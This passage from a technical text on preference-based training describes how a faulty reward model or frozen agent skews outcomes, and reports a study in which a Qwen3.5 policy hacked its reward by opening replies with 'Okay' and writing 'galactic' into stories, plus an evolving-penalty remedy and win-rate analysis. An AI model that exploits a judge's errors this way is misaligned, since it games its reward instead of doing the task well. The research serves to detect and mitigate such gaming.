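Vojnović shows that, in the network of agents described earlier, a faulty or manipulated reward model moves the outcome in proportion to its agent's share of long-run attention, not in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ agents. Suppose every other agent gives a central agent a fraction $a$ of its attention and keeps the rest for itself, while the central agent gives the others a total of $b$. The central agent's share is then $a/(a+b)$. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.1$, its share is 83%, regardless of the number of agents.

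An agent that never updates can have even more influence. In Vojnović's three-agent example, the agents settle on $y_1$ when they compare responses by win rate. If the central agent is instead a frozen model that the other two copy from, each of them ends up writing the central agent's favourite 71% of the time and $y_1$ 26% of the time, although both prefer $y_1$. A developer can calculate the attention shares before training starts, because they don't depend on anyone's preferences.

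### When training finds the judge's mistakes

A policy can exploit a judge without intending to deceive it, because training raises the probability of whatever scores well, whether the score reflects quality or an error by the judge.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes reward hacking in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model trained on Bradley–Terry rewards for clinical counselling and creative writing. The reward kept rising, but scores on outside benchmarks rose and then fell. By the end of training, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", up from almost none, and nearly all the stories contained the word "galactic".

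Their remedy, Dynalize, changes the reward during training. Every five steps, a separate language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and looks for undesirable patterns that the reward model seems to favour. It can add one penalty each time, and a judge then checks every new response against the whole list. The reward becomes

$$r(x,y) - 0.5 \times (\text{number of penalties that apply to } y)$$

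Each penalty works like a rubric criterion with a negative weight and stays on the list until no sampled response triggers it, so the scoring rule changes during training.

| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Writing, best | Writing, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Stopping at the best checkpoint would recover about three quarters of the final gap in counselling, but the developer would need a trustworthy benchmark to know when to stop. GLM 5.2, which proposed the penalties, also judged the main counselling benchmark, and this could have favoured Dynalize. But the final gap was slightly larger with Kimi K3 as the judge (4.06 against 3.54).

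Correcting the reward model did not stop the policy from exploiting it. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 comparisons targeting the known exploits to the original 30,000 or so and trained a new reward model. Its test accuracy barely changed (78.6% against 78.5%), and training a policy on it produced the same rise and fall in benchmark scores, with mostly different exploits.

Relative rewards alone don't prevent this either, since these experiments subtracted the group mean throughout. Subtraction cancels an error that affects every response in the group equally. The opening "Okay" therefore stops earning an advantage only once every reply begins with it, and a reply without it would then be at a disadvantage.

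Win rates ignore the size of a score gap, so they limit the effect of rare, large errors but amplify small, consistent biases between responses of similar quality. This fits the earlier image experiment, in which converting scores to win rates reduced the drift toward dark images. Replacing the judge with one that compares responses directly may also introduce new weaknesses, since style swayed pairwise verdicts in earlier tests more than it swayed scores given to each response separately.

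In the long run, a bias changes the outcome of win-rate training only if it reverses a majority. Suppose an unbiased judge would prefer a plain reply to one that begins with "Okay" 70% of the time. A bias that lowers this to 60% slows training, but the plain reply still wins. A bias that lowers it to 45% makes the "Okay" reply the Condorcet winner. A developer can't detect this change from the average win rate, which stays at one half, and has to compare the policy with a fixed opponent, using a judge that doesn't share the bias.
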